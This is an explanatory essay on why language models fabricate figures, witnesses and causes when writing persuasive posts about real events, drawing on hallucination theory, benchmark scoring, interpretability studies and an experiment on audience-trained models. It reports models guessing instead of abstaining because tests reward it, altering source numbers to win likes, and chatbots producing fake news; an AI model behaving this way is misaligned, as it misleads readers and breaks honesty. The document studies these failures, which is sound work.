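# Fabricated specifics in persuasive AI-generated text about real events

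## What a fabricated specific is and why news commentary invites it

A fabricated specific is a precise detail, such as a figure, name, date, quotation or cause, that a text presents as fact without support from any source. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce such details in text about real events. For example, a model might invent the death toll of an earthquake that did happen.

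A language model learns to predict the next word from a very large body of writing, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Its developer stops adding to the body of writing on some date, called the training cutoff. The model has no information about anything later unless a user or a search tool puts it into the prompt, the text to which the model responds. After this first training, post-training shapes how the model answers, including whether it fills in a missing detail or abstains, which means leaving the detail out or saying that it is unknown.

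The wider problem is usually called hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The research survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) also includes fluent text that lacks support from outside evidence. This broader definition suits news better because it covers details that the writer had no grounds for but that turn out to be true by luck.

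### The ferry terminal fire

In a made-up example, a news agency reports a fire at a ferry terminal. The report says ambulances took at least 12 people to hospital, and it gives no cause. Someone asks a language model for an angry post about the fire. The model writes that the fire hurt 14 people, including a nurse on a last shift before retirement, and that managers had ignored 37 safety warnings.

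A claim is a statement that a reader can check on its own. The model's sentence contains at least five: the 14 people hurt, the nurse among them, the last shift, the 37 warnings, and the managers who ignored them. The agency report supports none of these.

The 14 is an altered version of a real number. The change is easy to miss because "at least 12" does not rule out 14, and people hurt are a different group from people in hospital. The post also drops "at least", which turns a minimum into an exact count. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) gives a real example in which a news article reported at least 78 deaths and a model's post reported 80.

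The nurse is invented and has no counterpart in the report. Nobody can contact an unnamed nurse to check the story, and even a name doesn't guarantee that a person exists. In June 2026 Techdirt carried a complaint from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, about a site called News-USA Today. Within two months the site had quoted five supposed EFF experts, including a Sarah Chen and a Mikko Kopponen, none of whom exists. The EFF could confirm this from its staff list, but showing that no nurse was at the ferry terminal would take much more work.

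The 37 warnings are an invented statistic, since the report had no number to distort. An exact figure implies that somebody counted, so a reader may picture an inspector and a file of letters. Anyone who believes in the warnings will also conclude that negligence started the fire, although the agency has reported no cause.

### Knowledge gap and source drift

The same post could arise in two different ways. If the user typed a one-line request and the fire happened after the training cutoff, the model had no source for the details in its training data or its prompt. It filled this knowledge gap with something plausible, for statistical reasons that go back to next-word prediction. If the user instead pasted in the whole agency report, the prompt contained "at least 12" and the model still wrote 14. This is source drift, in which the model's text departs from a source it has.

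Researchers draw a similar line between "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" hallucination, though they disagree about where it runs. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, calls an output extrinsic when it is inconsistent with the training data. Its example is a model describing a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, including its collection of novels. It calls an output intrinsic when the output contradicts the prompt or lacks support there. Alansari and Luqman use "intrinsic" only for contradictions of the source and call unsupported additions "extrinsic". If the prompt included the agency report, the retiring nurse would be an extrinsic hallucination under Alansari and Luqman's definition and could be an intrinsic one under that of Bang and colleagues. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out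 that the choice of definition directly shapes what a test measures. Hallucination rates from two tests may therefore measure different things.

Source drift can even produce a true statement. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the prompt gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text it was given. This may be welcome in a trivia answer but would be a serious fault in a summary of a witness statement.

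The distinction matters mostly because the two problems have different remedies. A knowledge gap calls for a source or for abstention. Abstention keeps out invented content, as Bang and colleagues note, but it adds no knowledge, while retrieving documents can. With source drift, the right document is already in the prompt, so retrieving more does little good. A person or program has to compare the text with the source claim by claim. Grounding means making generated text depend on identified sources, so that a reader can trace each claim to one. It can close a knowledge gap, and it makes source drift easier to catch but doesn't rule it out.

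In the ferry example, the report gives no cause, so a model that supplies one both departs from its source and fills a gap. If investigators have not yet found the cause, a search will not find it either, and the model can be accurate only by not giving one.

Readers can seldom tell from a finished text how it was produced. A defence lawyer in New Mexico told the court that he had used ChatGPT to summarise trial proceedings for a murder appeal, according to The News International's *ChatGPT made up police testimony in New Mexico murder appeal* (2026). The filing contained invented police testimony and witnesses, and the state's Supreme Court held him in contempt. Such a filing would look much the same whether a lawyer had pasted in the full transcript or only described the case.

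### Lies, paltering and copied errors

Some false or misleading text about real events comes instead from users who want to deceive. Sood (2026), in *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles*, reported on tests in which the major chatbots wrote convincing fake news, ChatGPT most readily. Someone who requests a fake article knows it is fake, but the person who asked for an angry post about the ferry terminal got invented facts without asking for them and may publish them in good faith. A model that refused every request for disinformation could still write the ferry post, because the request is not dishonest.

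Fiction is simpler, because a model that invents a nurse for a short story has done what the user wanted. Alansari and Luqman distinguish this kind of deliberate creativity from hallucination, which neither the designer nor the user intends.

Paltering means misleading people with statements that are each true. Suppose the ferry operator had cut its maintenance budget last spring. A post that mentions the cut and then the 12 people in hospital contains nothing invented, yet most readers will conclude that one caused the other, which nobody has established. Checking the claims one at a time will not expose the misleading implication.

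A false detail that a model copies from a bad source falls outside the definition of a fabricated specific, because it has a source. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several models gave misinformation in reply, both before and after Full Fact had published its own articles on the claims. Outdated information is similar. Bang and colleagues describe a model with a cutoff of September 2023 that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games the answer is wrong, but it matches the training data, and they do not count it as a hallucination. Better or newer sources would fix both kinds of error, but they would help less with a model that departs from the sources it already has.

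### Why fresh news is a hard case

Commentary on a recent event favours invention, partly because officials have confirmed very little in the first hours, so a model asked for 300 angry words has few facts to fill them with.

The event may also have happened after the model's training data ends. Anthropic's specifications page *Claude Fable 5* lists a cutoff of January 2026 for a model released on 9 June 2026, so the model was about five months behind the news at launch. The current models that Anthropic lists have June 2026 cutoffs. These dates are approximate, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend up to a few months past the stated date. Even so, a model has no information about yesterday's fire unless it searches the web or the user supplies a report.

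Many chatbots can search the web, but they do not always do so when they need to. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web* describes a test by the magazine *Wired* in the hours after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen". ChatGPT denied a real event, while the ferry post added invented details to one, but the same missing information can cause both errors.

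News writing also encourages fabrication, because good reporting on a disaster contains the sort of detail that a model is liable to invent. When two high-speed trains collided in Spain on 28 October 2026, The Straits Times' *Two high-speed trains collide in Spain, at least 30 dead* (2026) quoted a passenger named Miguel, who had told a radio station about "a massive roar". A model can produce the same kind of paragraph without any passenger having spoken, because many such paragraphs appear in its training data.

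Researchers who want a model to imitate a style without inventing facts have to say so explicitly. *MANTIS* (2026), a method for stress-testing fake-news detectors, uses a model to rewrite articles in different styles. Its instructions for a tabloid version call for a forceful opening and a livelier rhythm but forbid exaggeration, invented suspense and any factual claim not in the original. Even the instructions for a sober newsroom style prohibit new experts, witnesses and sources. Someone who wants an angry post quickly is unlikely to include such restrictions.

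AI text in leading American newspapers also appears most often in opinion writing. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that a detector was 6.4 times more likely to flag opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* than news articles from the same papers, though it flagged only 4.5% of the opinion pieces.

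### Casualty figures that change

The Spanish collision shows how hard it can be to tell whether a number was invented. The first reports gave at least 30 dead. KSL's *At least 64 dead in high-speed train crash in central Spain* still has the earlier 30 in its web address, and CBS News' *High-speed train crash in Spain leaves at least 68 dead, dozens injured* gave a higher count. At about five the next afternoon, the national accident investigation authority posted a figure of 74 on the transport ministry's website, and several Spanish media outlets reported it. The authority soon corrected the number to 69, which the regional president had announced earlier that day, according to Xinhua's *Death toll of Spain train collision revised to 69* (2026).

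The web address of Euronews' *Death toll from Spain train crash revised to 69 as royals visit* (2026) still has the toll rising to 74, although the headline gives 69. The addresses of the Portuguese, Polish and Greek versions also contain 74. The article went online at 18:01 that evening and was last changed at 19:05. By 2 November, forensic staff had identified all 69 victims, but officials still described the toll as provisional, according to IANS's *All 69 victims of Spain's Urda train collision identified* (2026).

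A fair test of whether a detail was fabricated has to check which sources supported it at the time of writing. Suppose a post from half past five on 29 October gives 74 dead, and its writer got that figure from the investigators. A fact-checker who looks a week later finds 69 in the current reports and may well call the 74 a fabrication. A fact-checker can also make the opposite mistake. If the hospital count at the ferry terminal reaches 14 the next morning, the model's post will look well informed, although no source supported its 14 when the model wrote it.

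Death tolls can fall as well as rise. After a gas explosion at a coal mine in Shanxi, China, in May 2026, state media reported at least 90 dead, and officials then reduced the number to 82. A county head blamed the chaos at the scene and the company's unclear count of its workers, according to Hit 96.7's *China lowers death toll in Shanxi coal mine disaster to 82*. The official toll of Typhoon Maysak, which struck southern China in July 2026, rose from 39 to 159 over six weeks. Srikanth and Petley cite the typhoon in a 2026 article on disaster deaths, and add that conflicting numbers may measure different things. For the May 2024 landslide in Papua New Guinea, early articles reported more than 2,000 people buried, others reported 670 deaths, and later ones gave a figure of 200. People buried, estimated deaths and recovered bodies are separate quantities, so a writer who copies a number without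 saying what it counts can produce a false statement from an accurate source. Srikanth and Petley want disaster databases to keep every figure in the sequence, with the evidence for each revision. Such records would also help people judge whether a model made a number up.

### Invention before language models

Fabricated specifics about real events predate AI. *A General Note about Earthquake Casualty Totals*, a US Geological Survey web page archived in 2008, reports that over more than 40 years of earthquake alerts, first body counts were usually very low and the early estimates that followed were often much too high. Governments sometimes understated a toll for political reasons, while their opponents or people seeking more aid might deliberately inflate it. Compilers of earthquake catalogues copied from earlier ones, and occasionally an entirely fictitious earthquake appeared in so many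 that a catalogue without it seemed incomplete.

Automation makes text cheaper and faster to produce. In its complaint about its imaginary staff, the EFF observed that media companies use AI to generate news because it is cheaper than paying journalists. A user can generate 50 versions of the ferry post in a few minutes, each with a different victim. The larger change is that the publisher may not know what was invented. An aid-seeker who inflated a death toll knew which number was false and could retract it when questioned. The person who publishes the ferry post may not realize that the 37 warnings need checking, because the model presents them in the same even prose as the fire.

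## Why language models fill gaps with invented details

In November 2025, four researchers asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included a statement like "I don't know".

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this example to introduce a two-part explanation of why language models guess. First, learning to predict the next word leads a model to state some falsehoods, even if its training data contain none. Second, developers compare models using tests on which guessing has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. A September 2025 preprint contained an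 earlier version of the argument.

### Judging a statement and writing one

The first part of the explanation compares writing a statement with judging whether a given statement is true, a task Kalai and colleagues call the "is-it-valid" problem. They prove that a newly trained model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in judging.

The proof can be illustrated with a set of 1,010 plausible statements, 10 of them true and 1,000 false. The training text contains only true ones. After training, the model assigns each statement a probability, which is how often the model would write it. A simple classifier can use these probabilities to accept every statement above 1 in 1,000 (one divided by the number of false statements) and reject the rest. The classifier is then tested on a mix of statements. Half come from the training text, so they are true, and the other half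 are false statements picked at random.

The judge will sometimes accept a false statement. The 1,000 false statements share half the test equally, so each makes up 1 in 2,000 test items. The judge accepts a statement only if the model writes it more than once in every 1,000 tries. Each false statement it accepts therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's writing error rate as to the judge's error rate.

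The judge can also reject a true statement because the model gives it a low probability. Suppose that such statements make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. This step of the proof requires the model to be calibrated in the weak sense that it writes low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training text, here about 30% of the time. The 10 true statements each have a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, so together they account for at most 1% of everything the model writes. The other 29% must be false. The writing error rate is again about twice the judging error rate.

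The full inequality is:

writing error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − (true statements ÷ false statements) − calibration gap

The ratio of true to false statements is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The calibration gap should also be small, because training tends to reduce it. If a model put too much total probability on the statements above the cutoff, scaling all of those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training adjusts the model to make such improvements.

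### Birthdays and other one-off facts

The inequality implies more errors when the judging is harder. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has read enough text can tell "greetings" from "greatings". But birthdays are arbitrary, so if someone's birthday is missing from the training data, the model has no basis for choosing 4 March over the other 364 dates.

For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum hallucination rate for a newly trained model, which is roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times in training data, and models rarely get them wrong.

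The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many are missing from it, by a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in a large sample concern people who appear only once, about a fifth of further mentions from the same source will concern people who are not in the sample. A calibrated model gives dates for these missing people as often as the training text does, and it picks the right date about once in 365 tries. The facts that appear once are not necessarily among its errors, since it may have memorised them.

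The exact bound subtracts small corrections. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, a 20% share of one-off birthdays implies an error rate of at least about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20% in the same setting, so the rule is close to exact there.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the rule by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, simple programs that choose each item based only on the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The hallucination rate rose only half as much as the share of one-off facts, which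 is consistent with the theory because the models also became less well calibrated.

Miao and Kearns then trained four small, older language models on synthetic biographies, and hallucination again rose with the share of one-off facts. In one of these models, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%. They argue that the model became overconfident about the repeated facts, so it wrote them more often and wrote barely learned facts less often. But in two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%. These results cover only small models and formulaic facts. Two of the researchers who proved the theorem also reviewed the study for the journal, so the study is not a fully independent check.

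### From birthdays to casualty figures

Thousands of documents repeat the death toll of a famous earthquake, but the number of people hurt in a small fire may appear in only one local newspaper. If the theory is right, a newly trained model should invent more about minor events than about famous ones.

Yesterday's ferry terminal fire is a harder case than those the theorem covers. The theorem assumes questions come from the same source as the training text, so many of their answers appear in that text, but it has nothing about a fire that happened after the cutoff.

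In another way, casualty figures are easier to guess than birthdays. The theorem assumes that each fact has one correct answer and that all possible answers are equally likely to be correct. Injury counts don't meet the second assumption, because fires that hurt two people are far more common than fires that hurt 37. A model that has learned this can guess a small number and sometimes be right, though the number would still be fabricated. Injury counts also have fewer plausible answers. With 40 instead of 365, one of the corrections in the bound grows from about half a percentage point to about five, so the theorem guarantees less.

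The ferry post's other details are easier to get wrong. The claim about safety warnings is true only if there were warnings, managers ignored them, and there were 37. Very few of the sentences a model could write on this subject are true, and the true ones read the same as the false ones.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies to a model fresh from next-word training, so it does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers every question with "I don't know" never gives a false answer, though it is badly calibrated because the training text does contain answers. They expect a well-behaved chatbot to be poorly calibrated too, since it should withhold an answer where the newly trained model would guess. Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text is not enough to make a model do this, because the theorem's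 bound holds even when the text has plenty of them.

The mathematics also depends on idealised assumptions about facts. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of a bound Kalai and Vempala published in 2024 gives no information once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of statements missing from it. Kalai and Vempala remove the problem by adding an assumption about how regular the probabilities of facts are. Whether the facts in real news reports satisfy such assumptions is an open question.

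The rule about one-off facts does not explain every invention. Books and research papers are usually mentioned many times, on personal web pages and in other people's reference lists, yet language models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. They give a clearer example of a model's limitations causing errors from the 1980s and 1990s, when many language models predicted each word from only the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model has no information about whether the sentence began with "she" or "he". If both are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

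Source drift is the most important omission. If the agency report is already in the prompt, the share of one-off facts in the training data doesn't matter. The more general inequality still applies to a calibrated model, but it shows only that a model that cannot tell a faithful summary from an unfaithful one will write unfaithful ones. It gives no estimate of how often a model will change a 12 in the report to a 14, so researchers have to measure that directly.

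### Why post-training leaves the habit in place

Developers have many ways to make a model more truthful after next-word training, and Kalai and colleagues accept that these have reduced hallucination a good deal. They blame the tests used to evaluate models for much of what remains. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. For example, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero.

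Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential evaluations and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 out of 10 because it does not help the user, while a fair answer that contained hallucinations could get 5 or 6. Developers use test scores to choose training data, architectures and algorithms, so a test can encourage guessing even if nobody trains a model on its questions.

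Accuracy can be misleading, as tests of two OpenAI models show. Kalai and colleagues gave both models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning how answers would be scored and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
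| GPT-5-mini | make a best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | make a best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction to guess, o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. The bottom two rows show that the models can answer about the same number of questions correctly. GPT-5-mini made fewer errors because it abstained more often, and its errors increased when it was told to guess.

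One remedy is to penalize errors. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above the threshold t = L/(1 + L). With L = 3, the threshold is 3/4, so a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right would lose 2.6 points on average. Ordinary accuracy scoring has L = 0, so its threshold is also zero.

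Some exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that test writers should state the penalty in the question, a practice they call an open rubric. The model can then adjust to the stakes, and testers can check whether it does. The right penalty varies, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong guess about how many people a lift can hold.

In February 2026 they tried this on four leading models of the time. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The table shows the results when the question did not mention scoring. The error rates are differences between two published scores, so rounding may put them off by a percentage point.

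| Model | Right, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard cut errors in all four models, by about two-thirds in three of them, but it also lowered accuracy, so a developer who chose by accuracy alone would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, a model had nothing to gain by abstaining, so it compared its two answers and picked the better one.

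Stating the penalty also helped without the safeguard. With one point off for each error, Grok 4 scored 0.22 per question when the penalty was stated and 0.02 when it wasn't. But the models still guessed too much. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better to leave every question blank.

These results show that a useful safeguard can lower a model's accuracy score, but not how much of the guessing in current models came from such scores, since nobody has trained two otherwise identical models under the two kinds of grading. The four models are also only loosely comparable, because the experiment ran each one on its default settings. Developers have released newer models since February, so the table does not give current hallucination rates.

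Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. Someone asking for an angry post about a fire certainly doesn't, and may also prefer a post with more detail. Training on audience feedback can then reward the model for adding it.

### How small error rates add up

Answering a SimpleQA question takes one fact, while a persuasive post can contain dozens of claims. Suppose a post makes 25 claims, each with a 98% chance of being true, and an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another. The chance that all 25 are true is 0.98^25, or about 60%. At 90% per claim, it falls to about 7%. For a 95% chance that the whole post is true, each claim needs about a 99.8% chance of being true.

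Kalai and colleagues count a text as an error if it contains any falsehood. By that standard, a model that is right about 98% of its claims gets 40% of its 25-claim posts wrong. If a campaigner generated 50 different posts of that length, about 20 would contain at least one false claim.

Claims in a real post are seldom independent. If the ferry operator never received any safety warnings, then the stated number of warnings is wrong, and so is the claim that managers ignored them. When errors cluster like this, more posts are entirely true than you would get by multiplying the reliabilities of the individual claims, and the posts with errors have more of them. The average number of false claims doesn't change. If each of the 25 claims in a post is 98% reliable, there is still one false claim for every two posts.

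Claims also differ in how reliable they are. If 20 of the 25 claims restate the agency report and are each 99.5% reliable, while the other five are the model's guesses, each with a 50% chance of being right, the whole post has about a 3% chance of being true. Without the five guesses, the chance would be about 90%. An editor with little time would do better to look for claims that go beyond the report than to check all 25 with equal care.

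### Signals of a missing fact inside the model

Kalai and colleagues treat the model as a set of probabilities without examining its internal activity. Other researchers have asked whether that activity differs when the model lacks a fact. If so, the model invents some details even though it contains information that could have prevented it from doing so.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied two small Gemma 2 models from Google and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got everything wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, to look for features that respond to one group of names and not the other.

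The researchers found features for known names and features for unknown names, and both kinds worked across all four subjects. One known-name feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and one unknown-name feature responds to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent "20 Angry Men". The researchers also tried 283 song titles released after the models' training cutoff. The unknown-name features responded more to these titles, and the known-name features responded less. A model can therefore have some internal sign that a name is new to it, as happens with fresh news.

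To test whether these features affect the answers, Ferrando and colleagues altered them while the smaller Gemma model responded to 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined to answer almost every time when they strengthened the "unknown" feature, and much less often when they removed it. In one example, the model at first declined to answer a question about a made-up basketball player called Wilson Brown, but invented an answer after the researchers strengthened the "known" feature.

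The features seem to control how much the later parts of the network draw on the name. When a name is familiar, certain components pull stored facts from it and pass them towards the answer. The "unknown" feature weakens this step. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in a model trained only to predict the next word, and the same features influenced the chat version, which suggests that post-training adapted an existing mechanism. However, the interventions were very strong, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

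They also looked for signs of uncertainty about the answer itself. In an earlier small Gemma model, one feature partly separated the questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. Given one question of each kind, it ranked them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to passages about undisclosed information. One of the strongest examples is a news report in which the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

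Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, investigated why a model may answer despite such signals. They tested ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on three collections of questions. One has questions with no definite answer. Another pairs questions with passages that may not contain the answer, as when a reader asks what caused the ferry fire and the agency report doesn't say. The third has questions that require several steps of reasoning, and the researchers removed a document the model needed for some of them.

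Just before a model begins its reply, it has a score for every possible first word. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score for a word that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score for a word that would begin an admission of ignorance. A positive difference meant the model was leaning towards an answer, and the sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The difference was lower on average for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they could not answer. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

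Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components in the earlier layers push towards answering, and others in later layers push towards abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse the first push. A small program that read the activity of these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model at choosing whether to answer, and it wrongly abstained less often. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these hallucinations are a failure of control, not of knowledge.

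Both studies concern direct questions, whereas a news post can open with an accurate sentence about the fire and not mention the 37 warnings until its third paragraph. A measurement taken before the first word would miss that invention. Familiar names may also lead to invented details. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which the circuits that recognise names misfired and the model hallucinated. If the ferry terminal is in a famous port, a model might treat the port's name as known, although it has no information about the fire.

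### Why models prefer some digits

Language models choose some digits more often than others, which can affect the statistics they invent. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, connect this to Benford's law, which says that in many kinds of real data, about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. They found a similar skew towards small digits in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text.

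They then built a test of seven kinds of arithmetic and algebra problem, with more than 1,000 examples of each. Every digit from 0 to 9 appears equally often in the correct answers, but all six openly available models tested produced too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of the expected 10%. The skew was stronger where the model went wrong, with the first incorrect digit in an answer closely following Benford's law.

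Some of the errors were small cases of source drift, in which the model failed to copy a number correctly. In one problem, the prompt contained 14100 and the model wrote 14110. In another, Llama 3.1 8B had to identify the last number in a list, 8.26, but gave the one before it, 1.81.

Shao and colleagues traced the preference to the last layers of the networks. When they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, between 0.18% and 5.05% of the test answers changed from wrong to right, depending on the model and the task. But other answers changed from right to wrong, and overall accuracy moved by less than 1.5 percentage points in either direction. The result suggests that digit preference causes a few errors, but that switching off these neurons is not a practical way to prevent them.

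Shao and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they did not test news writing. They do not claim to have proved that the skew in the training text causes the skew in the answers. Digit preference is also a poor explanation for the examples in the previous section, because the first digit that changed became larger in both. The ferry post changed 12 to 14, and the real post that El and Zou reported changed 78 to 80.

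### Larger models and web search

When the facts have already been published, much of this invention should fade as models learn more of them and look up the rest. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the others on SimpleQA shows how much models can differ in what they know. Size also seems to help models abstain when they don't know the answer. Within each model family that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the larger model was generally better at separating questions it could answer from those it could not.

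Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions, such as the date of a birthday that no document lists, have no available answer. A test that scores only accuracy still rewards guessing on such questions, however few remain. Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations by other researchers in which even leading models failed to abstain reliably when a question concerned the unknown future, rested on a false premise or lacked necessary context. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably fixed this.

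In the first hours after a news event, a search may find only the agency report, which leaves many questions unanswered. Even when the report contains the answer, the model can misreport it, so the value of a search depends partly on how accurately the model uses what it finds.

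## What happens when models are trained to please an audience

Audience training, which is post-training that rewards a model for the messages an audience prefers, could make source drift more common. El and Zou tested its effects in simulated markets for sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. The social media test is closest to the ferry terminal example because the model had to turn a real news article into a post.

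### Training on likes

El and Zou took their articles from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail news stories, using 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing. They trained two small, openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They prompted the models to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

For each training article, the model wrote two posts. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 readers with different personalities, each of whom chose one post to like. The readers saw only the posts, so they could not check them against the article.

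El and Zou compared two ways of training a model on readers' choices between two posts. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model further on the post most readers preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discards the other post. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each reader thought of the two posts.

Both methods made the posts more popular. After text feedback, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained version in 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. Llama's posts gained less, winning 52.4% of comparisons after text feedback and 52.8% after rejection fine-tuning.

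The post that changed 78 deaths to 80 came from this test. Its source article reported a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, that targeted the Hazara Shia community. The untrained model wrote that the explosion had injured many, without giving figures. The version trained by rejection fine-tuning wrote that the blast had left at least 78 dead and 180 injured, as the article did. The text-feedback version wrote "killing 80 and injuring 180".

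### From 17 posts to 49

El and Zou counted such cases by having GPT-4o judge whether each test post contained a number or other quantitative claim that was not in the prompt. They called this disinformation. The table shows the share of posts GPT-4o flagged, averaged over three rounds of judging. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment in which each simulated reader had an age, sex, education level, income and type of home area instead of a biography.

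| Model | Training | Readers with biographies | Readers with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 1.66% | 2.70% |
| Qwen3-8B | rejection fine-tuning | 3.97% | 2.38% |
| Qwen3-8B | text feedback | 4.79% | 4.79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 7.78% | 5.86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | rejection fine-tuning | 6.64% | 4.39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | text feedback | 5.53% | 5.66% |

With the first audience, text feedback nearly tripled Qwen's rate, from about 17 posts to 49, which is the 188.6% increase in the paper's abstract. Llama's rate fell from about 80 posts to 57, even though readers liked its posts slightly more. Trained Llama still had a higher rate than trained Qwen, so the choice of model mattered as much as the training.

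With the second audience, only Qwen with text feedback got worse. The untrained models had learned from neither audience, yet their rates differed between the two experiments, which gives an idea of how much the rates vary by chance. Llama's two untrained rates differed by nearly as much as its rate dropped after training. Chance is a less likely explanation for Qwen's rise under text feedback, because the rise happened with both audiences. But in the second experiment, the increase was 77%, from a starting rate of 2.70%.

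El and Zou had GPT-4o answer the same question about the campaign speeches, which the models based on the biographies of real candidates for Congress. The share of speeches with unsupported numbers rose by 22% to 27% for both models with the first audience, but did not change on average with the second.

The question GPT-4o had to answer was narrow. An invented witness or quotation would not be flagged, while a correct statistic the model remembered from training would count as disinformation. Rounding 78 to 80 would count too. That may explain the Quetta post, although a careful writer would have said "about 80". El and Zou checked 20 of the posts by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 18. If GPT-4o were wrong about one post in ten across all 1,024, it would make about 100 mistakes, more than the number of posts it flagged. Twenty posts are too few to confirm rates this low.

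It is also unclear how closely simulated readers match real ones. El and Zou tested this only for sales. People who compared pairs of product descriptions chose the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in the simulation, so the simulated shoppers seem realistic. Nobody showed the news posts to people. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrication, so someone who had read about the Quetta bombing elsewhere might notice the wrong figure.

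### Why an audience may reward invention

The three Quetta posts suggest how audience training could lead a model to invent details. Simulated readers could see that one post gave a death toll and another did not, but they could not tell whether the toll was right. If readers prefer specific posts, "at least 78" and "80" earn the same reward. Training then makes the model more likely to give numbers, but not more likely to copy them correctly.

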